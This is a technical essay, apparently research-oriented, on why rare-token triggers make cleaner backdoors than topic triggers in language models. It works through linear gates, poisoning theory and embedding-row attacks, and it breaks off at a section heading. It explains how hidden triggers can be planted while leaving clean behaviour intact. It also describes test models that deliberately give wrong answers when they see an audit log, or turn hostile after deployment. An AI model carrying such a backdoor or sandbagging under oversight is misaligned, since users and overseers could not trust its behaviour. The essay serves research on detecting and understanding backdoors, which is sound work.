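# Why a rare token makes a cleaner trigger than a topic: how separable representations affect conditional behaviour in neural networks

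## What does it mean to gate a behaviour on a token or on a topic?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Developers can change its behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning. A model can learn to answer as usual on most inputs but differently on inputs with a particular feature. That feature is the trigger, and the gate is the learned computation that detects it and switches on the other behaviour. Security researchers, who mostly study attackers who install such a gate on purpose, call this arrangement a backdoor.

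A token trigger is a fixed piece of text. A semantic trigger depends on what the input means, however it is worded. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "syntactically-triggered" and "semantically-triggered".

Two hypothetical models serve as examples throughout. The string model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains the nonsense string "abc123", and the fish model does so whenever a question is about fish. Otherwise, both act like ordinary assistants. Both resemble models from real experiments. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied models that print one fixed hostile sentence when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes in which only the fish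 dishes contained poison.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary data can produce a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles the harmful examples, even though nobody deliberately created a gate. The cue is then something the harmful examples had in common, more plausibly a topic, a format or a setting than a nonsense string. The range of prompts that contain the cue determines which users encounter the misbehaviour and which safety tests miss it.

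### From text to hidden vectors

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Each token is a word, part of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while an unusual string is split into smaller pieces. A string can therefore be rare even if all its pieces are common. For example, "abc123" may well split into "abc" and "123", which are both common in ordinary text. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long.

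Every token has a number, which the model uses to look up a row in a table. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and $d$ numbers in each row, where $d$ is the width of the model. The row is the token's embedding. At this stage, the embedding doesn't depend on context, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan.

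Context comes in through the layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the result as a running total, which in simplified form is

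$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}(a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the perceptron of layer $k$ have added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The total $h_\ell$ is the hidden vector at layer $\ell$; the technical literature calls the stream of such totals the residual stream.

The string model and the fish model already differ at $h_0$. Before any processing, $h_0$ contains the pieces of "abc123" at their own positions. It also contains some information about the topic of fish, in the embeddings of words like "cod" or "trout". But the fish model can represent "What goes well with what we caught in the harbour this morning?" as a question about fish only after several layers have combined its words.

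### Directions as the carriers of features

A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and we can measure how far the point lies along any direction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the view used in most interpretability research, which is that certain directions in the space of hidden vectors have a function, and these directions are the features. In the classic example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", so the difference behaves like a direction for gender that does not depend on the pair of words.

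*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea as a sum. If an input involves the concepts $C_1, \dots, C_n$, and each concept $C_i$ has its own vector $c_i$, then the hidden vector is $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$. For a question about grilling mackerel, $h$ would be something like a cooking vector plus a fish vector plus a vector for "this is a question", and so on.

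To read a feature off such a sum, a later part of the network can take a dot product: multiply each number in $h$ by the matching number in a weight vector $w$, and add up the results. The dot product $w\cdot h$ is large when $h$ points along $w$ and zero when the two stand at right angles. Researchers use the same operation as a measuring device, the linear probe, for instance to estimate from a hidden vector how likely the model's output is to be in French. The simplest possible gate is a probe that the network has built for its own use:

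$$g(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h - b).$$

Here $b$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 (shut) and 1 (open). Substituting the sum of concepts for $h$ turns $w\cdot h$ into $w\cdot c_1 + \dots + w\cdot c_n$, so each concept in the input contributes in proportion to its vector's component along $w$. A gate for fish therefore also responds somewhat to any concept whose vector points partly in the same direction as the one for fish, which might well include boats or seaweed.

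All this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* points out is assumed in much interpretability work, often without being stated. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the hypothesis into two claims, that models store features linearly and that later layers can also read them linearly. Even with both restrictions, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons. These features cannot all be orthogonal, since a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ orthogonal directions. No feature therefore has a dimension entirely to itself, and an "unused" direction is one along which ordinary inputs hardly ever point.

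### A conditional policy and the numbers that judge it

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $T$ for the trigger,

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{A}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x,\\ p^{B}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p^{A}$ is the special behaviour and $p^{B}$ the usual one. For the string model, any text editor's search function can settle whether $T$ is in $x$. For the fish model nothing can settle it so neatly. Is a question about dolphins about fish? Is one about the lease of a sushi bar? The model draws a line of its own from the examples it saw, and the line may be blurred: *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is overt racism in the user's prompt and whose chance of firing rises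 with how strong the racism is. A learned policy is closer to a mixture,

$$p(y\mid x) = g(x)\,p^{A}(y\mid x) + (1-g(x))\,p^{B}(y\mid x),$$

with $g(x)$ somewhere between 0 and 1.

Fixed strings do not guarantee a sharp boundary either. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger, a single token set off the smallest model (270 million parameters) about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough to do so.

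We can judge a gate by two rates. The hit rate, which security papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs on which the special behaviour appears. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, on which it appears. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a case close to the fish model in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer any request about fruit with the same one-sentence refusal. It gave this refusal on 91 of 100 new prompts about fruit and on 1 of 100 harmless prompts. With only one false positive, the true rate could easily be several times higher than 1%, or close to zero.

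A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which clean inputs it was measured on. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports rates over 5,000 general-purpose queries, a common choice. Few such queries mention aquariums or harbours, so a gate on the topic of fish could wrongly open on every one that does and still have a false positive rate near zero. Detecting this requires a second measurement, on clean inputs that resemble triggered ones.

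A model can also get worse on clean inputs without any false positives. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for clean inputs, so the fish model might become slightly worse at tax questions without ever showing the gated behaviour on them. Here, interference means any change in the model's outputs on clean inputs that comes from learning the gate. The amount of interference to expect depends on separability, which is how well the model's internal vectors distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones.

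### Three things that papers call semantic triggers

In the plainest case, the trigger is a topic, such as fish or fruit. In the work of Das and colleagues, it is a particular politician or company. A trigger can also combine two topics. Another model by Qin and colleagues shows the gated behaviour only on prompts that involve both fruit and snow sports.

A behaviour can also be gated on a situation that the prompt describes. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks, includes a model that deliberately gives wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a system log showing an audit of the model, and another that turns hostile when it reads news headlines from 2023, which stand in for the world after the model's release. The headlines can be about anything, so the model has to infer the date from the events they report. A word list that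 detects a topic such as fish fairly well would be of little use here. People who worry about scheming models also tend to have situations in mind, for instance a model that behaves worse once it believes that oversight is low.

The third sense is an instruction in ordinary words that the experimenter appends to the prompt. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained models on harmful advice, ending every prompt with a request to answer only within start and end tags. The models gave almost no misaligned answers unless the request was present. Saxena calls the request a semantic trigger because reworded versions also produce misaligned answers. In one model, the original request produced 21.8% misaligned answers, a direct paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%, compared with less than 0.2% without a request. In a second experiment,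 the training prompts asked for a response starting with "it looks like a duck". Replacing that phrase with "it quacks like a duck" raised the rate of misaligned answers from 17.5% to 23.8%.

These results do not establish that the trigger's meaning activates the behaviour. Both paraphrases of the first request still name the two tags, and every variant in the second experiment still contains the word "duck", so a gate on those tokens would produce much the same pattern. Saxena argues that changing a single character would disable an ordinary backdoor, but the fragments that set off the DEPLOYMENT models show that fixed-string gates can tolerate substantial damage to the string. An appended instruction is best treated as closely related to a fixed string, whatever it is called. The same applies to the "semantic triggers" in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, which are combinations of one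 to five words.

Some triggers can act as either a token or a situation. A line of code that installs version 2.12.0 of a software library is a fixed string, but it also indicates a time, since nobody could have installed that version before its release. If version 2.13 or an equally recent version of a different library also triggers the behaviour, the model has learned to respond to the date, and the gate is a situation gate. It is a token gate if only the exact string works. The label describes the gate the model has learned, so we can't determine it from the training examples.

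### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument for why a rare token should make the cleaner trigger is short.

1. A rare token moves the hidden vector in a direction that clean inputs leave almost empty.
2. A gate that reads only this direction receives almost no signal from clean inputs, so a model can learn it with little interference.
3. A topic has no such direction to itself, because clean inputs share many of the features that mark it.
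4. Therefore a topic gate needs more contrast data than a rare-token gate to work equally well, and with equal data it misfires more often.

Contrast data are training examples that lack the trigger and show the ordinary behaviour. The most important are near misses, which closely resemble the trigger. Suppose the fish model's training set consisted of harmful answers about fish and harmless answers about tax. "Fish" would separate the two groups perfectly, but so would "food", "animals" or "the sea", and nothing in the data would favour one over another. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) analyses emergent misalignment in these terms. If a context occurs in training only with bad answers, the model can condition its behaviour on that context, and generic good examples don't correct this because they never show the context with a good answer. Making the gate narrow requires adding the missing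 cases, such as harmless answers about other foods and other animals. In the models of *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, roughly half of the examples that bear on the trigger are near misses with ordinary answers.

Most of the string model's contrast data needs no special preparation, since practically any text without "abc123" will do. Its gate may well open on "abc124" too, but this causes very few false positives because hardly anybody types "abc124". The vertical bar is a counterexample, because tables and computer code are full of vertical bars, and a gate that responds to one will open on a lot of ordinary text.

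The premises start with uneven support. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) found that triggers worked better the further their embeddings lay from those of the training data, which fits the first premise. Das and colleagues suggest something like the third, that topic triggers have more diffuse internal representations and need broader changes to the model, but they offer this as a hypothesis, and their concern is how hard a backdoor is to remove.

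The argument concludes that a rare token makes a cleaner trigger than a topic, not that a topic gate can't work, so the fruit model's 91% and 1% don't refute it. A topic gate would count against the argument only if it needed as little contrast data as a rare-token gate, or fired as rarely on inputs that nearly match its trigger. The weakest part of the argument is probably the link between the first two premises. A rare token may well have an embedding far from all the others, but a gate several layers up reads a hidden vector that every layer in between has added to, and the token's signal must still be separate at that point.

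## Why would a gate on an unused direction leave clean behaviour alone?

The argument is easiest to check for a linear gate, whose score on an input is just the dot product $w\cdot h$. Suppose that clean inputs never have any component along a certain direction $u$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1. Adding the trigger to an input with ordinary content $c$ moves its hidden vector a distance $s$ along $u$:

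$$h = c + s\,u, \qquad u\cdot c = 0.$$

For the string model, $c$ could be a request for a cake recipe and $s\,u$ whatever "abc123" adds to it. Now take the weight vector $w = u/s$. Its score on a triggered input is

$$\frac{u}{s}\cdot(c + s\,u) = \frac{u\cdot c}{s} + u\cdot u = 0 + 1 = 1,$$

and its score on a clean input $h'$ is $u\cdot h'/s = 0$. The gate opens fully on every triggered input, whatever the content, and stays shut on every clean one. If the model already computes some useful output from $h$ with other weights, adding $u/s$ to those weights changes the output on clean inputs by exactly zero. There is no interference at all.

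The weight vector $u/s$ has length $1/s$, so a trigger that moves the hidden vector only slightly needs large weights. The result also requires clean inputs to have no component along $u$. If they typically had a component of $0.2s$ along $u$, as they might if $u$ were the direction for a topic, they would score 0.2.

### How one training example changes the output on another

A harmless gate may exist without training ever finding it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights a little after each example so as to reduce the loss $L$, a measure of error on that example. When the output is $f(h) = w\cdot h$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $L'h$, where $L'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. A step of size $\epsilon$ is therefore a multiple of the input itself:

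$$\Delta w = -\epsilon L'\,h.$$

On any other input $h'$, this changes the output by

$$\Delta f(h') = \Delta w\cdot h' = -\epsilon L'\,(h\cdot h').$$

A step on one input changes the output on another in proportion to their inner product. For a step on the triggered input $c + s\,u$, that inner product is $c\cdot h'$ if $h'$ is clean, and $c\cdot c' + s^2$ if $h'$ is another triggered input with content $c'$. The trigger adds $s^2$ to the effect on triggered inputs and nothing to the effect on clean ones. But the shared content still contributes, so a step that trains the string model to misbehave on a cake recipe containing "abc123" also pushes it towards misbehaving on cake recipes without the string.

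We can work out how large this effect gets. Suppose the weights start at zero and training consists of a single triggered example with a target score of 1. Every step adds a multiple of $c + s\,u$, so training ends at

$$w = \frac{c + s\,u}{|c|^2 + s^2},$$

which gives the same text without the trigger a score of $|c|^2/(|c|^2+s^2)$. If the content and the trigger are equally long, that is 0.5, and the gate is half open on a clean input. One clean example fixes this. With the untriggered text added to the training set at a target of 0, the only solution that training can reach is $u/s$.

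Variety among the triggered examples also partly reduces the interference. If the contents of $N$ triggered examples all have length $|c|$ and are orthogonal to one another, training strengthens each content once and the trigger $N$ times. The score on an untriggered version then falls to $|c|^2/(|c|^2+Ns^2)$, or about 0.09 for ten examples with $|c| = s$. Only clean examples can cancel the interference from what all the triggered examples share besides the trigger, such as being questions in English. In the linear case, clean examples remove the interference completely if their vectors span the space of clean inputs.

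The same formula holds approximately for small steps in a deep network, but the gradients of the network's output on the two inputs replace $h$ and $h'$. These gradients can overlap even if the hidden vectors at some layer are partly orthogonal, because both inputs pass through the same later weights. The exact zero therefore belongs to the linear case, and in a real network we should expect a small number at best.

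### How many gates fit

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied how many gates of this kind a class of models can learn. They considered classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, and a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest errors on its training set. The memorization capacity of a class of models is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from clean data, that the models can label in any combination while still classifying clean data correctly.

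Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor of the type they define is possible exactly when this capacity is at least 1, counting only groups that a permitted trigger can produce. A capacity of 10 allows ten different triggers at once.

For linear classifiers, the count is simple. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions and clean data fill a subspace of $k$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - k$. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and clean data in 1,000 dimensions, there is room for at least 3,096 triggers. The proof extends the $u/s$ construction by giving each unused direction $u_i$ its own term:

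$$w = w_{\text{clean}} + 2M\sum_{i} t_i\,\frac{u_i}{s_i}.$$

Here $w_{\text{clean}}$ is the correct classifier, $M$ is the largest score it gives to any clean input, $s_i$ is the length of trigger $i$, and $t_i$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, that trigger $i$ should produce. On clean inputs all the added terms are zero. On an input with trigger $i$, the added term contributes $2M$ towards the new label, while the original classifier can contribute at most $M$ against it.

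The capacity drops to zero if clean data fill the space. Manoj and Blum analyse a case where the possible inputs form a solid convex body, clean data occur in every part of it, and the classifier's boundary is a flat plane through the origin. Tilting that plane by any amount moves it across a wedge of the body, so the classifier gets the clean inputs in that wedge wrong.

That result covers only flat boundaries. A more flexible model can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole input space. Suppose the inputs are points on a line segment, the correct label switches twice along it, and the learner may use up to 12 switches. Manoj and Blum show that the learner can then memorize at least five isolated points, since each one uses two of the ten remaining switches. A gate can therefore use either an empty direction or the model's spare flexibility. A topic gate may have to rely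 on flexibility, because its triggered inputs lie among clean ones.

The direction of a nonsense string isn't chosen to be orthogonal to ordinary text, but in high dimensions this may not matter much. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with high probability when $d$ is large enough compared with $k$. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) gives the geometric reason, which is that a random vector lies mostly outside any fixed subspace of low dimension. On average, a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length falls inside. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 40$, that is about 1%. For $k = 1{,}000$ it is 24%, so the part inside is about half as long as the whole vector. How much this helps a real token depends on how its embedding compares with a random vector and on how many dimensions ordinary text fills.

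Memorization capacity is also an all-or-nothing measure. A direction counts as used whether clean inputs vary along it by a millionth of the trigger's length or by ten times that length. A gate would make almost no errors in the first case, but showing this requires a theory that accounts for how much clean inputs vary along a direction.

### When no direction is quite empty

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) supplied such a theory. Its clean data again fall into two classes, but may vary in every direction. The attacker adds the vector $s\,u$ to a share $\rho$ of the training examples and labels them 0, whatever their true class. The inputs can be raw data or a network's hidden vectors.

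The theory compares three average errors of the trained model: $R_{\text{clean}}$ on clean inputs, $R_{\text{trig}}$ on triggered inputs, and $R_{\text{mix}}$ on the mixture of both that it trained on. Let $q$ be the probability that a clean input lies more than $s/4$ from the centre of its class, measured along $u$. For squared error, the upper bounds are

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C\,q}{1-\rho}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C\,q}{\rho},$$

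where $C$ is a constant. (They require the trigger to be long compared with its overlap with the difference between the two classes. A trigger orthogonal to that difference always qualifies.) More data usually shrink $R_{\text{mix}}$ towards zero, but they do nothing to $q$, which depends only on the trigger and on how clean data are spread. If clean inputs rarely stray far along $u$, then $q$ is tiny and both errors can be small. The share matters too. At $\rho = 0.2$, the bound multiplies the bracketed errors by 1.25 for clean inputs and by 5 for triggered ones.

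The lower bounds show that this price is real and doesn't just reflect a loose proof. Let $\nu$ be the lowest density of clean inputs in a small region about one trigger length from the centre of their class. For squared error,

$$R_{\text{clean}} \ge C_1\rho^2\nu^2 - C_2\sqrt{R_{\text{mix}}}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \ge C_1(1-\rho)^2\nu^2 - C_2\sqrt{R_{\text{mix}}}.$$

If clean inputs often have representations close to those of triggered inputs, the model is trained on similar vectors with conflicting labels. Both errors therefore stay above some minimum, however many examples are used.

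It follows that for a trigger of given length, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off fastest. With Gaussian data, this is the direction of least variance. Wang and colleagues also work out how long the trigger must be. They call a gate successful if the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast, with growing sample size $n$, as the error of a model trained only on clean data. Suppose that error shrinks like $n^{-a}$. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ along $u$ has at most $2e^{-s^2/32\sigma^2}$ of its probability further than $s/4$ from the centre, and for this to keep pace with $n^{-a}$ we need roughly

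$$s^2 \ge 32\,a\,\sigma^2\ln n.$$

The squared length must therefore grow in proportion to $\ln n$, and Wang and colleagues prove that the gate fails below some multiple of $\ln n$. Going from a hundred examples to a million triples $\ln n$, so the trigger has to become only about 1.7 times as long. The standard gets stricter because the clean model used for comparison keeps improving, not because extra data damage the gate.

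In the same formula, the required trigger length goes to zero as $\sigma^2$ does, and by the theorem, a trigger of any length succeeds in a direction where clean data don't vary at all. Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for generative models and illustrate it with an image generator that takes a digit label as its input. They added an eleventh label, "10", which is close to a pure case of an unused direction because clean examples never use it. They trained the generator to produce a 7 with a square in the corner when given this label. It learned to do so, and its images for the ordinary labels stayed close to the clean training images.

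They also simulated the Gaussian case. Two classes of points in the plane were centred at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Each training set had 100 points, about 20% of them triggered. They tested triggers of length 1, 3 or 5 at angles of 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees to the line from one centre to the other, and ran each combination 20 times. The learner predicted the label of a new point by averaging the labels of nearby training points.

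Longer triggers gave fewer errors on both clean and triggered inputs. The angle had a large effect on errors for triggered inputs, which were lowest at 90 degrees. Errors on clean inputs changed much less with the angle, though they were higher at small angles. At 0 degrees, a trigger of length 5 moves the centre of one class from $(3, 0)$ to $(-2, 0)$, into the other class.

These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of variance. The 90-degree direction has the least variance and is also the only one of the five that is orthogonal to the difference between the classes. Either property could explain why it did best. A simulation with the larger variance in the vertical direction would have separated the two explanations.

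In an image experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the brightness of a square patch in the corner of small photographs. At a pixel value of 15 out of 255, the network gave the intended wrong label to 87% of triggered images and labelled 90% of clean ones correctly. With a stronger trigger, at a value of 30, both figures rose, to 99% and 93%.

### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the effect

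*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reaches what at first looks like the opposite conclusion, that the hit rate rises and then falls as the trigger in training gets stronger. The paper studies linear classifiers trained on two Gaussian classes with a penalty on large weights. Its theory covers the case where the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, whereas classical results assume far more examples than dimensions.

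The difference is that Wang and colleagues test with the same trigger they use in training, while Flynn and colleagues vary the trigger's strength in training but test with a trigger of fixed strength, such as a sticker of limited size on a road sign.

A stripped-down calculation with a single direction shows why this matters. Let $w$ now be the weight along $u$, and let clean data have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in that direction. The target is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The learner minimises

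$$\rho\,(1 - ws)^2 + \sigma^2w^2 + \lambda w^2,$$

which gives

$$w = \frac{\rho\,s}{\rho\,s^2 + \sigma^2 + \lambda}.$$

The weight $w$ is small for a very short trigger because the benefit of raising it is outweighed by the added noise and penalty. As the trigger gets very long, $w$ approaches $1/s$, the weight from the linear gate at the start, which is small because a long trigger needs little weight to reach a score of 1. In between, $w$ is largest at $s^2 = (\sigma^2+\lambda)/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 + \lambda = 0.05$, the numbers are as follows.

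| Trigger length in training | Weight along $u$ | Score, test trigger equally long | Score, test trigger of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A longer trigger is always better when training and testing use the same one. If the test trigger is fixed, the score peaks and then falls as the training trigger gets longer. Flynn and colleagues' exact result for squared error has the same form, with $s$ in the numerator and a constant plus a multiple of $s^2$ in the denominator. They show that the peak also exists for other common losses.

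The formula also gives low-variance directions a larger weight at every trigger length, because the variance $\sigma^2$ appears only in the denominator. If $\sigma^2+\lambda$ falls to a quarter of its value in the table, the weight at $s = 1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for squared error, the direction of least variance gives the largest weight if the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the difference between the classes.

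A token has the same embedding in training and in use, so the third column applies to the complete string. The last column is closer to the case of a damaged trigger, such as a fragment of the string. A strong trigger should then produce a gate that responds only weakly to fragments. The DEPLOYMENT models that single tokens could activate don't match this prediction, unless one of the five tokens supplied most of the signal.

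Flynn and colleagues' more important result for clean behaviour is that stronger training triggers raise accuracy on clean inputs. Examples with a weak trigger look like ordinary members of one class but carry the label of the other. To fit them, the learner reduces the weight on features that distinguish the classes, which interferes with clean behaviour even if the gate never fires on a clean input. A strong trigger removes this conflict. Flynn and colleagues prove that, in the limit of unlimited data and for losses that vanish on confident correct answers, the learned weights approach those that the clean examples alone would have produced as the trigger grows.

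The proof uses the same idea as the $u/s$ gate. It starts with the weights learned from clean examples alone and adds a component of $1/\sqrt{s}$ along $u$. This component shrinks to zero as $s$ grows, but it raises the score of a triggered input by $s/\sqrt{s} = \sqrt{s}$, which grows without limit. The triggered examples then have almost no loss, so they no longer affect the other weights.

With unlimited data, this recovery in the weights would barely affect clean accuracy, because a classifier's decisions depend on the direction of its weight vector, not its length. With limited data, the weights also contain random error, which more easily obscures a weaker class signal. On photographs from two classes, with about one dimension for every three examples, Flynn and colleagues attribute roughly 20% of the variance in the classifier's scores to this error. They also trained a ResNet-18,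 a standard image network, on the same two classes, with a two-by-two-pixel patch on 5% of the examples. As the training trigger grew stronger, clean accuracy rose, while the hit rate peaked and then declined. Triggers in low-variance directions worked best. This is encouraging evidence that the results extend beyond linear models, but the image task was small, and an image patch is very different from a token in a language model.

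### How far the assumptions hold

The calculations so far add the same vector $s\,u$ to every triggered input. In a language model the addition can vary, since attention may copy more of the signal from "abc123" to later positions in one prompt than in another. This variation matters little when the direction is empty. If $s$ ranges from 5 to 15 and the weight vector is $u/10$, triggered inputs score between 0.5 and 1.5 and clean ones still score zero, so any threshold between 0 and 0.5 separates them. Manoj and Blum's basic existence theorem doesn't need a constant vector either. It requires only that the trigger always push some unused feature the same way and leave unchanged the features that clean data use. The error bounds of Wang and colleagues and the formulas of Flynn and colleagues do assume a constant vector, so they are harder to apply to a topic, because questions about trout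 and questions about aquariums don't differ from other questions by one fixed amount.

All of these results also need a learner that can fit both behaviours. Wang and colleagues assume that the error on the mixed data shrinks as fast as the error of a clean model on clean data. This is reasonable for a flexible learner with plenty of data, but it overlooks the large weights that short triggers need. Manoj and Blum show that a limit on the weights can make a short trigger impossible to fit. Suppose that clean inputs of one class must score $-1$ or less, and the same inputs with the trigger must score $+1$ or more. A trigger of length $s$ then has to add at least 2 to the score, which takes a weight vector of length at least $2/s$. If the limit on length only just allows the learner to separate the clean classes, no permitted weights can fit a trigger shorter than the gap between the classes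 and their boundary. So "any length works" holds for a learner that is free to use large weights. Fine-tuning that runs for only a few steps, or that penalises large changes, may not let the weights grow enough, and a rare token would then need a strong signal as well as an unused direction.

These theories also differ from fine-tuning in that they treat the vectors as fixed and train only the classifier applied to them. Fine-tuning a whole network can change the vectors too, so it might make a trigger more separable than it was at the start, or move clean inputs into a direction that was previously unused.

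The last assumption, made by Wang and colleagues, is that the share of triggered examples, $\rho$, stays fixed as the dataset grows. They leave open what happens when it shrinks towards zero, but suspect that the answer depends on the learner. For instance, if the learner takes a vote among the nearest $k$ training examples, clean examples could outvote the triggered ones if there were far fewer than $k$ triggered examples. Manoj and Blum show that for a learner that can fit the whole training set without error, the number of triggered examples matters, and their share can be vanishingly small.

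These two positions are compatible. Suppose that there are $m$ triggered examples among $n$, so that $\rho = m/n$, and that the error on the mixture shrinks like $A/n$ for some constant $A$. In an empty direction $q$ is zero, and the upper bound on the triggered error becomes

$$\frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{\rho} = \frac{A/n}{m/n} = \frac{A}{m}.$$

Under these assumptions, the size of the dataset cancels out, so adding clean text doesn't weaken the guarantee for triggered inputs, even though it makes triggered examples a smaller share of the training data.

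## Do rare tokens really occupy unused directions?

The embedding table is the one part of a language model where the theory of unused directions holds exactly. Looking up a token's row is the same as multiplying the table by a vector that has a 1 in that token's place and a 0 in every other token's place. The vectors for any two tokens are orthogonal, so a token that never occurs in clean text has a direction that clean text never uses.

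Training preserves this separation. Write $e_r$ for the row of token $r$, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $h_{0,t}$ for the vector that the model looks up there. The gradient that reaches the row through the input is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_r} = \sum_{t\,:\,x_t = r} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{0,t}},$$

a sum over the positions where the token occurs. If it occurs nowhere, the sum is empty and the row stays where it is, apart from any general shrinking of weights during training. For the same reason, changing the row can't alter how the model processes a text that lacks the token, however many layers follow.

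### Gates made from a single row

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) used this fact to build triggers into classifiers based on BERT, a text-reading network from Google that was standard at the time. They changed only the weights in one rare word's embedding, so that any text containing that word would get the label they chose.

The original classifier labelled 92.55% of film-review sentences correctly. Altering the single row left that accuracy unchanged and gave a hit rate of 100%. Fine-tuning the whole classifier for the same purpose also gave a hit rate of 100%, but lowered clean accuracy to 91.51%. When the only training text was unrelated material from Wikipedia, whole-model fine-tuning cut clean accuracy to 62.39%, not far above chance for two labels. The single-row change left it at 92.55%, again with a hit rate of 100%.

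After the row change, clean accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points on one larger test set (two or three of 25,000 reviews) and by 0.03 points on another (about 120 of 400,000). The triggers were two-letter strings such as "cf" and "mb", so a few clean reviews probably contained them.

Different embedding rows can also hold different triggers. On a task with five labels, Yang and colleagues changed five rows, one for each label. All five hit rates were close to 100%, and clean accuracy didn't change. Giving a trigger its own row protects clean outputs but doesn't guarantee that the trigger will work on other kinds of text. A row tuned on short review sentences had a hit rate of 73% on longer product reviews.

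Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, argued that rare words hardly occur in clean data, so their embeddings have little or no effect on the main task but can still sway the output when the words appear. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages the changes they send in. Yoo and Kwak let a small minority of participants alter the embedding rows of a few rare tokens. Clean accuracy was practically the same as in runs without the attack, and the better of two methods reached hit rates of 87% to 99%. The backdoors survived the averaging because the honest participants' texts hardly ever contained the rare tokens, so their updates to those rows were close to zero. When the minority altered the entire embedding table instead, clean accuracy and the hit rate both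 fell.

Both experiments used small classifiers from an earlier generation, and neither shows that rare tokens occupy unused directions in the space of hidden vectors. Yang and colleagues did not change the later layers, so the new row could only affect the output through directions those layers already responded to. Clean outputs stayed the same because the model never looks up the row when it processes clean text, and this would have been true whatever direction the row pointed in.

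### Three properties in one word

The argument's first premise, that a rare token has an almost empty direction to itself, runs together three properties:

1. The token is rarely active: clean text hardly ever contains it.
2. Its embedding is orthogonal to clean data: it has almost no component along the embeddings of the tokens that clean text does contain.
3. Its embedding is distinct from those of other rare tokens.

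A token can be rarely active and still be far from orthogonal to clean data. For example, a rare misspelling of "because" might have its own embedding row, but a well-trained model should give it an embedding close to that of "because".

Rare activity is enough if training changes only the token's own embedding row. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the layer weights, which act on every input, so orthogonality matters too. Distinctness determines which other unusual strings will activate the gate. If the token isn't distinct, its gate could have a false positive rate near zero on ordinary prompts and still activate on half of the unusual tokens in the vocabulary.

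### More tokens than dimensions

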